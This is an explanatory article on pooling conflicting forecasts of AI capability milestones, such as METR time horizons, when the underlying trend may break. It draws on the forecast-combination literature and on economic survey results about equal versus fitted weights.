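# How to combine conflicting AI forecasts when the trend may be breaking

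## What it means to pool forecasts, and what a trend break is

Pooling forecasts, which statisticians usually call forecast combination, means merging several forecasts of one quantity into a single forecast. The best-known early example dates from 1906, when Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a judging competition and found that their average was very close to the true weight. A 1969 paper by Bates and Granger popularized the idea among statisticians. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecast combinations* that nearly 14% of the forecasting papers published in 2021 dealt with it.

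AI forecasts conflict often enough that they need to be pooled, or combined into one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when an AI model would first complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), and 2037 among members of the public. Anyone who has to plan around that date needs one forecast, preferably with a probability for every year, but the usual pooling methods can give results that differ as widely as the original forecasts. Most AI forecasts also extend a past trend in some form. After a trend break, meaning a lasting change in the process behind a series, every forecast that relies on the old trend is misleading.

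### Where the forecasts come from

Forecasts of AI come from people's judgement, explicit models and market prices. People can use evidence that isn't in any data series, such as a rumour about an unreleased system, a laboratory's hiring, or a suspicion that a test has become too easy. But outsiders cannot check how they weighed that evidence, and panel members who read the same announcements tend to make similar errors.

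An explicit model is a written rule that turns data into a forecast, so anyone can rerun it with other assumptions. Many explicit models for forecasting AI start from the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs each AI on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 80% horizon in the survey question is the shorter task length at which that chance is 80%.

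Trend extrapolation extends the horizon's past growth, but the forecaster must still choose which period to extend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

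The third source is a market price. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, it implies a probability of about 30%, ignoring fees, interest and traders' appetite for risk. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and they can respond to news within minutes. But prices exist only for questions someone has listed, and they are not very informative when few people trade. Traders also consult the same surveys and trend lines as everyone else, so a price that agrees with those sources may add little information.

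### Four pooling rules and one example

Take N forecasters who each give a probability p for an event, or a whole distribution over dates. Write Fᵢ(x) for the probability that forecaster i gives to arrival before date x, and Qᵢ(u) for the date before which forecaster i places a share u of the probability (the u-quantile). With equal weights, the common rules are:

- Mean of probabilities, or linear pool: F(x) = [F₁(x) + … + F_N(x)] / N.
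- Average of quantiles: Q(u) = [Q₁(u) + … + Q_N(u)] / N.
- Median: the middle forecast when all N stand in order of size.
- Geometric mean of odds: turn each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), compute o = (o₁ × … × o_N)^(1/N), and convert back with p = o/(1 + o).

A pool can also use performance weights, which count each forecast in proportion to its measured past accuracy. However, equal weights match or beat fitted weights so often that economists call this the combination puzzle.

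Suppose three forecasters predict when some milestone will arrive. Each gives a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of two years. The curves are centred on the start of 2028, 2029 and 2030, so the probabilities of arrival before 2031 are 93%, 84% and 69%. If the third curve were centred on the start of 2039 instead, its probability of arrival before 2031 would fall to 0.003%.

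| Pooled probability of arrival before 2031 | Centres 2028, 2029, 2030 | Centres 2028, 2029, 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 82% | 59% |
| Average of quantiles | 84% | 31% |
| Median | 84% | 84% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 85% | 12% |

While the forecasters roughly agree, the choice of rule hardly matters. Once they fall into two camps, it decides the answer.

The median gives the dissenter no weight, which protects against a wild guess but also discards a correct warning. It is also unstable when forecasters are split into camps. If the second forecaster moved to 2038, the median would drop from 84% to 0.02%. By contrast, a single very confident forecaster can dominate the geometric mean of odds, whether or not that confidence is justified, because one near-zero number pulls down the whole product.

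The linear pool and the quantile average have the same mean, the start of 2032, but very different widths. The linear pool's variance is the average variance of the members plus the variance of their centres, here 4 + 24.7 = 28.7, so its standard deviation is 5.4 years. The quantile average has a standard deviation of two years however far apart the camps are. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that, in general, shifting the forecasts apart leaves the variance of their quantile average unchanged. When the members differ only in location and scale, the quantile average also keeps their common shape (*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, 2026), so in the example it is one bell curve in the gap between the camps. Half its probability lies between late 2030 and spring 2033, where the linear pool puts 9%. *Flexible Model Aggregation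 for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the contrast with two separated normal curves, whose linear pool has two humps while their quantile average has one.

### Scoring a forecast

Choosing a pooling rule requires a measure of accuracy. For a single event, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

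For a whole distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) computes the Brier score of "arrival before x" at every date x and adds the results up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where y is the actual date and the bracket equals 1 from that date on. The result is in years. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, it equals the plain error in years.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proved that for both scores, the linear pool's score equals the average score of its members minus a measure of their disagreement. The second column of the table gives an example. If the milestone arrives before 2031, the three Brier scores are 0.004, 0.025 and 1.00, with an average of 0.343, and the linear pool scores 0.167. If it does not, the average is 0.526 and the pool scores 0.350. The pool improves on the average by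 0.176 either way. The linear pool therefore never does worse than its members' average score, but it can easily do worse than the best member, which would be the better choice if it could be identified in advance.

Another common score, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) found that each score has a matching pool, which is the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. Choosing a pooling rule therefore partly means choosing how heavily to penalize confident errors.

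### Which rule suits which disagreement

On the CRPS, where lower is better, the linear pool beats the quantile average when one camp is right but loses to it when the truth lies between them. If the milestone in the example arrives at the start of 2029, the linear pool scores 1.5 years and the quantile average 2.0. If it arrives in 2039, the scores are 4.6 and 5.9. If it arrives in 2032, between the camps, they are 1.7 and 0.5. When the camps stand for "the trend holds" and "the trend has broken", it seems more natural to expect one of them to be right, though a partial break would put the arrival date between them.

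It also matters whether the members are calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they put at 70% happen 70% of the time. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* established that the quantile average always has a lower variance than the linear pool, which helps if the members are calibrated. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide. A quantile average of overconfident forecasts can be too narrow, and the paper proposes a compromise between the two methods. Krüger showed that averaging quantiles can also turn calibrated forecasts into an uncalibrated pool.

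Cooke's examination of 49 studies gives some evidence of how overconfident real experts are. The 530 experts in these studies also answered questions from their field with known answers, and only 26% of them passed a standard test of statistical accuracy. The quantile average failed the same test in 28 of the 49 studies, while the equally weighted linear pool failed it in two. The studies covered subjects such as volcanoes and public health, and most used fewer than 20 test questions, so the result does not transfer directly to AI. It is still a reason to start from the linear pool, which is wider, unless the forecasters have shown good calibration.

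The geometric mean of odds is more contested. Its main theoretical appeal is that, unlike the linear pool, it gives the same result whether one pools the forecasts before or after updating on evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. For example, if the evidence triples everyone's odds, it also triples the pooled odds.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that taking the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Forecasts of an arrival year have the same structure, since a milestone can first arrive in only one year. Rescaling the total to 100% fixes this, but then the probability of one event depends on which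 other events someone asked about. The essay recommends averaging probabilities when one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, averaging probabilities gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

A commenter on the essay replied with a simulation in which calibrated experts see the same unfolding news at different times. The more extreme forecasts tend to come from the better-informed experts, and averaging the logarithms of the odds performs best. He added that this method, or the median, also does better on resolved questions about single yes-or-no events on the forecasting site Metaculus. These positions are compatible, because the linear pool is the right choice for date distributions from rival models but may not be for single probabilities from people with unequal information.

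No kind of average works well when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, each finds independent evidence against a claim, and both move to 25%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds against the claim by 3, so together they multiply the odds by 9. The right answer is therefore 10%, but any average of the two forecasts is 25%. Extremizing, which means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, is a rough correction for this. It makes the forecast worse when the experts have read the same evidence.

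### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Averaging works because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel. Let N forecasts be right on average, with equal error variance s² and correlation r between any two errors. The variance of their mean has N terms of size s² and N(N − 1) terms of size rs², all divided by N²:

variance of the mean = s² (r + (1 − r)/N).

The part with N in it shrinks as forecasters join. The part s²r stays. It is the shared error, the portion of their mistakes that the forecasters have in common. Setting this variance equal to s²/n, the variance for n independent forecasters, gives the effective number of forecasts:

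n = N / (1 + (N − 1) r).

If 20 forecasters each have a typical error of two years and their errors are independent, the typical error of their mean is 0.45 years. If their errors instead have a pairwise correlation r of 0.5, it is 1.45 years, and the 20 forecasters are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding 80 similar forecasters lowers the error only to 1.42 years, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r = 2 independent forecasters. If the original 20 are instead joined by one outsider whose error is equally large but independent, giving the outsider's forecast half the weight cuts the error to 1.23 years. This supports pooling across judgement, models and markets rather than enlarging one panel, provided the errors of these sources really differ.

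In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this equivalence for normally distributed errors and found that under positive dependence, the value of each added source can fall very rapidly. Strong dependence is usual. Wang and colleagues observe that forecasters tend to work from overlapping information with similar methods, so their errors seldom fall neatly on both sides of the truth.

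### Kinds of break, and how a break creates shared error

A regime is a period over which one trend holds. It can end in either a level shift or a slope change. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every 210 days, which multiplies it by 3.3 in a year. In a level shift, the series jumps and then continues at its old growth rate. For example, a new training method might immediately double the horizon, which then goes back to doubling every 210 days. A forecast from the old trend would remain too low by a factor of two. In a slope change, the growth rate itself changes. If the doubling time falls to 135 days, a forecast from the old trend is too low by a factor of 1.95 after one year, 3.8 after two and 7.4 after three.

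After one year, the two breaks have left the series in almost the same place, but their forecasts diverge from there. More data would separate them, but waiting for it makes the forecast late. Noise lengthens the wait, and AI measures are noisy at the top of their range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR staff, described capabilities in November 2026 as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of that update, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

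A break damages a pool by way of the correlation r. Split each forecaster's error into a common part b, which comes from the trend line they all used, and a private part u. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is then

r = Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(u)).

Within a regime, the trend line is nearly right, so the forecasters' shared error, b, is small. If b has a standard deviation of half a year and each forecaster's individual error, u, has a standard deviation of one year, the correlation between forecasters' errors, r, is 0.2, and 20 forecasters are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones. Allowing for a break might raise the standard deviation of b to two years while leaving u unchanged. The correlation then rises to 0.8, and the effective number of forecasters falls to 1.2. A single forecaster's typical error doubles, from 1.1 to 2.2 years, while the pool's more than triples, from 0.55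 to 2.0 years, because pooling cancels only individual errors and most of the error is now shared.

Forecasters need not all have the same b, because models that adapt to new data at different speeds will miss a break by different amounts. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason combinations do well in unstable series. They also cite work showing that after a sudden shift, a previously less accurate model may outperform the former best one, which is an argument against dropping models from the pool because they did poorly before the shift.

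A more direct remedy is a mixture over regimes, a forecast that gives each possible trend a probability and adds up what each implies. With probability q that the trend has broken,

F(x) = (1 − q) F_old(x) + q F_new(x).

This is a linear pool of trends rather than forecasters. From a starting horizon of five hours, the 210-day trend implies a horizon of 56 hours after two years, and the 135-day trend implies 212 hours. Reporting only the 56-hour figure amounts to setting q to zero. The value of q has to be estimated from evidence about the break. The spread of a panel's answers is a poor substitute, because twenty forecasters who extend the same trend will agree closely whether or not it still holds.

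## Economic surveys: why the simple average often beats fitted weights

In economic surveys, a simple average of forecasts often beats one that gives more weight to the more accurate forecasters. This is called the combination puzzle, because weighting by accuracy seems like it should help. Economists have tried such weights since 1969, and they have unusually good records for testing them. Central banks ask professional forecasters the same questions every quarter, and the true figures for growth, inflation and unemployment follow within a year or two. Whether to expect the same result with AI forecasts depends on what causes it.

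### The weights that minimize error

The method that Bates and Granger proposed in 1969 starts from two forecasts that are right on average. Let their errors e₁ and e₂ have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the error of the pool has variance

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal weight,

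w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / D, with D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

D is the variance of the difference between the two errors. Putting w* into the first formula gives the pool's smallest possible variance, V* = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / D.

Suppose two forecasters of economic growth have typical errors of 1 and 1.2 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Then D is 1.24, and the better forecaster should get a weight of 0.84/1.24, or 0.68. The pool's error variance is 0.871 with that weight and 0.910 with equal weights, against 1 for the better forecaster alone. Equal weights therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in variance, 0.090 out of 0.129.

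The optimal weight can fall below 0 or above 1. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues state in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this happens when the correlation between the two forecasters' errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 0.83 here. At a correlation of 0.9, the better forecaster gets a weight of 1.29 and the other gets −0.29. A negative weight makes sense if the two usually miss in the same direction and one misses by more, because the gap between their forecasts then helps estimate the error they share. It also makes the pool depend heavily on that pattern continuing.

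The weights for N forecasts come from the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances and covariances of their errors: w* = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1), where 1 is a column of N ones. For a survey with 34 members, Σ has 595 different entries, all of which have to be estimated from past errors.

### What estimating the weights costs

The variance formula is a parabola in w, so it can be rewritten as V(w) = V* + D(w − w*)². Equal weights therefore give a variance D(w* − ½)² above the minimum. A fitted weight ŵ also adds variance because it changes with the sample. If ŵ equals w* on average and is independent of the forecasts it multiplies, the extra variance is D·Var(ŵ), as Claeskens and colleagues show. If the weight and the forecasts come from the same data, the combined forecast can also be biased, even when the individual forecasts are not.

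Fitted weights beat the simple average of two forecasts only if the standard error of the fitted weight is smaller than the distance between the optimal weight and one half.

The pool's error equals e₂ − w(e₂ − e₁), so the best w can be estimated by regressing e₂ on e₂ − e₁. With T past outcomes, the squared standard error, Var(ŵ), is about V*/(TD), and estimating the weight adds about V*/T to the pool's mean squared error. The table applies these formulas to a case where the first forecaster's typical error is 1 and the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

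| Second forecaster's typical error | Optimal weight on the first | Variance, optimal weights | Variance, equal weights | Variance, weights fitted to 30 outcomes | Outcomes needed before fitted weights win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.845 | about 82 |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.871 | 0.910 | 0.900 | about 22 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.964 | 1.188 | 0.996 | fewer than 10 |

If one forecaster is 10% better than the other, a quarterly survey needs about 20 years of outcomes before the gain from fitting a weight exceeds the error from estimating it. A survey that asked one question a year would need 82 years. Each additional forecaster adds another weight to estimate, which raises the error variance by roughly V*/T, where V* is the minimum variance and T is the number of past outcomes. With 34 forecasters and 85 quarters, the total increase is at least 33/85, or 39%, of the minimum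 variance.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, proposed that this estimation error explains the puzzle, based on simulations and a second look at an earlier study by Stock and Watson. They also supported the common advice to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. In the example with typical errors of 1 and 1.2, that gives the better forecaster a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.68. Ignoring the correlations moves the weight away from the optimum but makes it vary much less from sample to sample.

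Claeskens and colleagues measured this trade-off by generating 30 observations of an artificial series, fitting weights to two forecasts of the next value, and repeating this a million times in each of 26 settings. In the 13 settings where the two forecasts were equally accurate, the full Bates–Granger weights made the error variance 3 to 4% larger than equal weights did, while the simplified weights added about 1% at most. In the other 13, where accuracy usually differed, the full weights clearly beat equal weights in only five settings, reducing the variance by up to 16%, and lost in seven. The simplified weights, which don't require estimating any correlation, provided most of the benefit of weighting. They beat equal weights in ten of these settings, by up to 14%, and lost in the other three by less than half a percent.

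### Results on real economic data

Stock and Watson (2004) named the puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country, each of which could produce a separate forecast of growth. These individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than a benchmark that used only past values of growth. Combinations of them often beat that benchmark. The most successful combinations, including the simple mean, were the ones that responded least to how well the individual forecasts had done recently.

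Stock and Watson found this hard to reconcile with the theory of combining forecasts in a stable environment, and estimation error explains only part of it. The calculation above assumes that a fixed optimal weight exists and that more data will reveal it. If a predictor works for a decade and then stops working, the optimal weight changes, and a long record can be as misleading as a short one.

In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) ran a similar test on human forecasts, using the European Central Bank (ECB) survey of professional forecasters of the euro area, which has run quarterly since 1999. They compared the simple average with trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, and several other schemes, using the survey record to simulate forecasts made in advance. Only a few schemes beat the simple average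 for growth and unemployment, but more did so for inflation. Because some schemes can win by luck when many are tried, they applied White's reality check, a test that accounts for the number of methods tried. After that correction, they warned against assuming that the gains would last.

Fitted weights have done better in forecasting competitions, at least where data are plentiful. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight pool came third on the yearly series in the 2018 M4 competition. But the method that came second overall used thousands of series at once to learn how to weight a handful of standard models, according to *Flexible global forecast combinations* (Thompson, Qian and Vasnev, 2022). Economic surveys are the opposite, with many forecasters and few outcomes.

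### Could the tests be too weak to tell?

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that much of the puzzle comes from how researchers build and test pools. In one simulation, they pooled two forecasts whose optimal weights were 0.25 and 0.75. They used half of each sample to fit the weights and the other half to test whether the fitted pool beat an equally weighted one. Although equal weights were wrong, the test rejected them less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000, which is 250 years of quarterly data. So when a study of an economic survey finds no significant difference between two weighting schemes, that result is very weak evidence about which is better.

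A companion paper, *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (Zischke, Martin and colleagues, 2022), showed that in large samples the random variation in a pool's measured performance comes from estimating the underlying models, and that estimating the weights adds none, to a first approximation. This is still consistent with the estimation-error account. With two forecasts and 100 outcomes, the error added by estimating the weights, V*/T, is 1% of the variance, which the noise in any comparison can easily hide. That error is no longer small when there are 34 forecasts.

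Weak tests can explain why researchers so rarely establish an advantage for fitted weights. They explain less convincingly why the simple average wins so regularly, since noise alone should favour each side about equally. Explaining that pattern requires either errors in estimating the weights or weights that go out of date.

Frazier and colleagues also offer a remedy. The usual practice is to fit each model separately and then choose the weights. They show that fitting the models and weights together, in a single step, produces a pool that will beat equal weights except in trivial cases. When they did this for a well-known example that forecasts S&P 500 returns, the puzzle disappeared. A team pooling its own statistical models can use this remedy, but the ECB can't because it has no way to re-estimate human forecasters.

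### Weak members, duplicates and breaks

The accuracy of an equal-weight average depends on which forecasts it includes. If four forecasts have independent errors with variance 1, their mean has an error variance of 0.25. Adding a fifth independent forecast whose typical error is four times as large raises that variance to 0.80, so it would be better to leave it out. But a less accurate forecast can still be worth including. In this example, the fifth forecast improves the average as long as its typical error is less than 1.5 times that of the others.

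Duplicates do harm less visibly, because copying a forecast multiplies its weight in the average. The average of two independent, equally good forecasts has half the variance of either. If nine more copies of one of them are added, the variance rises to 83% of a single forecast's, even though none of the forecasts is bad. Including several models built on the same dataset has a similar but weaker effect.

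Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) tested both problems in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They started with two useful forecasts and added a third that was worthless, an exact copy of one of the first two, or a distorted version of one. The simple average became less accurate each time. The accuracy of AFTER, a method that updates each forecast's weight according to its past errors, hardly changed.

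The simple average may owe part of its reputation to screening done before the methods are compared. Professional forecasters discard their own bad models, and researchers usually pool models that have already passed some selection test. In a simulation with 20 candidate models, AFTER's average error was within 1% of the simple average's when only the top 10% of models entered the pool, and 3 to 6% better when the top 80% entered. Weights fitted by regression were at most 2% worse than the simple average in the smaller pool but 14 to 16% worse in the larger one, because there were more weights to estimate.

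Sometimes one forecast already contains all the information in the others, and the best a pool can do is match it. In other cases each forecast has part of the information, and a pool can beat them all. AFTER is designed to match the best forecast and regression to beat it, which is more ambitious and needs more data. The unavoidable added error is of order log(K)/T for matching the best of K forecasts over T periods, and of order K·log(1 + T/K)/T for finding the best weighted average when the record is long. Fitted weights sometimes lose because a method built for one situation is used in the other.

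Another of their simulations provides the strongest evidence against equal weights during a trend break. In a series of 150 observations, each value depended on the previous four values for the first 50 observations, on the previous two for the next 50, and on only the previous one for the last 50. Six models, using between one and six past values, supplied the forecasts. Qian and colleagues computed weights from either the whole history or a rolling window of the latest 40 or 20 observations. The table gives the average squared error over 100 repetitions, scaled so that equal weights score 1.

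| Weighting method | Whole history | Last 40 | Last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.64 |
| Inverse error variance | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AFTER | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

When the weights were estimated from the whole history, every method did worse than the simple average, because much of the data came from before a break. A short window removed the outdated data but left fewer observations, which were enough for AFTER and the inverse-variance weights but too few for regression.

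This supports weighting by recent accuracy, but the setting favoured that method. The six models always included one with the right form for the new dynamics, so recent errors could help identify it. In a quarterly survey, twenty observations would also take five years to collect, and another break might come in that time. The gain was at most 5%, which is small compared with what an unfavourable choice of method could lose.

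### Shrinking and trimming

Several compromises keep some of the information in past accuracy without trusting it fully. Shrinkage moves the fitted weights part of the way toward equality:

weight = k/N + (1 − k) × fitted weight,

where k = 1 gives equal weights and k = 0 the fitted ones. With k at one half, the three cases in the first table have variances of 0.827, 0.888 and 1.028 after 30 outcomes. In the first case that is level with equal weights, and in the second it beats both equal and fitted weights. In the third, where the forecasters differ most, it captures the greater part of the available gain. Half-and-half is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows how different the forecasters really are.

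Statisticians often shrink weights by adding a penalty to the quantity they minimize. Thompson and colleagues, for example, add λ times the sum of the squared weights to the pool's error variance. Among weights that sum to one, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so a large λ pulls the solution toward them. Banning negative weights also limits how extreme the solution can become. Thompson and colleagues credit Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) with adding this restriction. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, the 2012 paper, computed optimal weights for the ECB survey's growth and inflation forecasts.

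Trimming leaves out some forecasts, either the highest and lowest in each round or those from the people with the worst records, and averages the rest equally. Wang and colleagues cite work in which trimming the extremes did well when individual forecasts varied a lot. Choosing which people to remove is harder because they have to be identified from the same short record. Because forecast records are often so small, Diebold and Shin list both the choice of members and the case for shrinkage among the unresolved issues in pooling. In Thompson and colleagues' tests on the ECB survey, choosing the best subset for each variable and averaging it equally gave errors 0.5% larger than those of the full average in 2017–2019 and 1.2% larger in 2020–2021. Both kinds of trimming are riskier around a break because the outlying forecast may come from the one person who has noticed the change.

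Qian and colleagues suggest treating the simple average as a forecaster. Their procedure computes the simple average, a regression pool and an AFTER pool, then uses AFTER to combine the three. They proved that the procedure's average error is only slightly higher than that of the best of the three, and that the gap shrinks as the record grows. The user therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which situation applies.

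### Fitted weights before and after COVID-19

Thompson and colleagues' main test shows what happens to fitted weights when a break occurs. They used forecasts from 34 regular participants in the ECB survey for six tasks: growth, inflation and unemployment, each one and two years ahead. They fitted separate weights for each task but penalized differences between the tasks' weights, because someone who is good at predicting unemployment may also be good at predicting growth. They call this soft global combination. The data determined the strength of that penalty and, in the version shown here, of the shrinkage.

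The figures are mean squared errors relative to equal weights, averaged over the six tasks, with the best and worst task in brackets. A figure below 1 means the fitted weights had the smaller error.

| Weighting method | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each task, fixed light shrinkage | 1.06 (0.27–2.35) | 1.05 (0.91–1.27) |
| Separate weights, tuned shrinkage | 0.84 (0.42–1.49) | 0.97 (0.83–1.03) |
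| Partly shared weights, tuned shrinkage | 0.80 (0.42–1.56) | 0.97 (0.81–1.06) |
| Separate non-negative weights, tuned shrinkage | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) | 1.00 (0.97–1.07) |

Before the recession, fitted weights were an exception to the puzzle, with average errors as much as 20% lower than the simple average's. Most of that gain came from choosing the amount of shrinkage well, which by itself lowered the ratio of their error to the simple average's from 1.06 to 0.84. Sharing information between tasks contributed the rest. Fitted weights were still risky, since the best method's error on its worst task was 56% larger than the simple average's. With only 12 quarterly outcomes per task, a few unusual quarters could have produced much of the difference in either direction.

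From 2020 the advantage almost vanished. Across all the versions Thompson and colleagues tried, soft global combination beat equal weights in only about half the cases. They had stopped fitting the weights at the end of 2019 to keep the extreme pandemic figures from distorting them, so the weights reflected only pre-pandemic conditions. They suspect a structural break. The spread of the average forecaster's errors changed significantly for growth and inflation but not for unemployment, and the mean error did not change significantly for any task. Eight quarters are too few to conclude much from the non-significant results. They advise using equal weights until more post-break data accumulate.

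The bracketed ranges point to a further reason. They became much narrower after 2020, from 0.42–1.49 to 0.83–1.03 for separate weights with tuned shrinkage, so it mattered less which weights anyone used. Shared error would have exactly this effect. Since the weights add up to one, a pool of forecasters with common error b and private errors uᵢ has the error

b + w₁u₁ + … + w_Nu_N,

and b stays the same whatever the weights are. None of the ECB's forecasters had a pandemic in their 2019 forecasts, so b became very large in 2020 and dominated the error of every pool. Reweighting can help with a break only if some members of the pool miss it by less than others.

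## Economic series after a sudden shift: why extrapolation fails and how forecasters adapt

After the average of a series shifts, even a model that fitted the past perfectly can miss in the same direction quarter after quarter. Reweighting a pool of forecasts cannot fix this if they all have the same fault, so economists have also tried to make the individual forecasts adapt faster. Their methods give recent data more influence, which reduces the systematic error but makes the forecasts noisier.

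### Why the errors keep the same sign

Many economic models assume that a series returns to a long-run average. Suppose growth has averaged 2%, and each quarter it closes half of any gap to that average. The model's forecast is then

forecast = latest value + ½ × (2 − latest value).

If the long-run average drops to 0% while everything else stays the same, growth starts closing half the gap to 0% instead. The table leaves out random noise.

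| Quarter after the shift | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Forecast plus previous error | Error after this correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.13 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0 |

Each forecast starts from the latest outcome, so it reflects the fall in growth, but it still misses because the model keeps predicting a recovery toward 2%. The error equals the share of the gap that the model closes times the shift in the average, here ½ × (−2) = −1. Forecasts for later dates miss by more. Once growth has settled at 0%, the model still forecasts 1.9% for four quarters ahead.

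Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show that even a forecaster who knows the exact process that generated the past data will make this error. But a model that omits relevant variables still gives unbiased forecasts as long as the averages do not change. If the effects of the explanatory variables change but the average of the series does not, forecasts become less precise but remain unbiased. They therefore attribute most forecast failures to shifts in averages rather than to badly specified models.

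The average can also be a growth rate, so a change in the slope of AI time horizons is this kind of shift. A forecaster who keeps extending the old line makes a larger error every period, but one who restarts the line from the newest value each time makes a constant one-step error, as in the table.

### When pooling helps

Pooling removes this kind of error only if the shift pushes different models in different directions. In *Pooling of Forecasts*, Hendry and Clements (2002) simulated a variable that depends equally on two drivers, and used two models that each included only one driver. They then raised the average of one driver by one standard deviation just before the forecast.

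When the drivers had a positive correlation of 0.75, the model with the shifted driver predicted too high by 1.12 on average, because its coefficient on that driver also reflected the effect of the missing one. The other model lacked the shifted driver and predicted too low by 1.00. Their simple average was almost unbiased, with a mean squared error of 0.31, against 2.52 and 1.64 for the two models. When the correlation was −0.75, both models predicted too low, by 1.13 and 1.01, and the average had a mean squared error of 1.94, worse than the better model's 1.64. Weights fitted to the pre-break data gave errors of 0.34 in the first case and 1.49 in the second, so neither weighting scheme was better in both cases.

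These simulated shifts occurred in a driver of the forecast variable. When the forecast variable itself shifts after the forecasts are issued, all methods usually miss in the same direction, and averaging them neither solves the problem nor makes it worse. Their errors diverge in the following periods, because some methods adapt while others keep predicting a return to the old mean. Weights fitted before the break can then favour the wrong model, which contributes to the combination puzzle.

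Hendry and Clements also reanalysed the data on output from Britain's gas, electricity and water industries in Bates and Granger's 1969 paper. Bates and Granger had pooled a straight-line trend with an exponential one. The sum of squared errors was 263 for the line and 84.4 for the exponential, but 78.8 for a pool with 16% of the weight on the line. The pool did better because the line predicted too low and the exponential too high. Adding the average past error to each exponential forecast reduced the exponential's sum to 77.0. When both trends were corrected this way, no weighted average of them did better than the exponential alone. Starting each forecast from the latest value instead of the fitted curve reduced the exponential's sum to 59.0. In this example, pooling removed bias indirectly and was less accurate than methods that corrected it directly.

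### Correcting a forecast by its latest error

The most direct remedy is to add the latest error to the next forecast. In the noiseless table above, this removes the error from the second quarter on. In real data, the latest error also includes that quarter's random noise, which the correction adds to the next forecast. If the noise has variance σ² and the model's systematic error is b, the expected squared error is σ² + b² without the correction and 2σ² with it. The correction reduces the expected squared error only when b is larger in size than σ.

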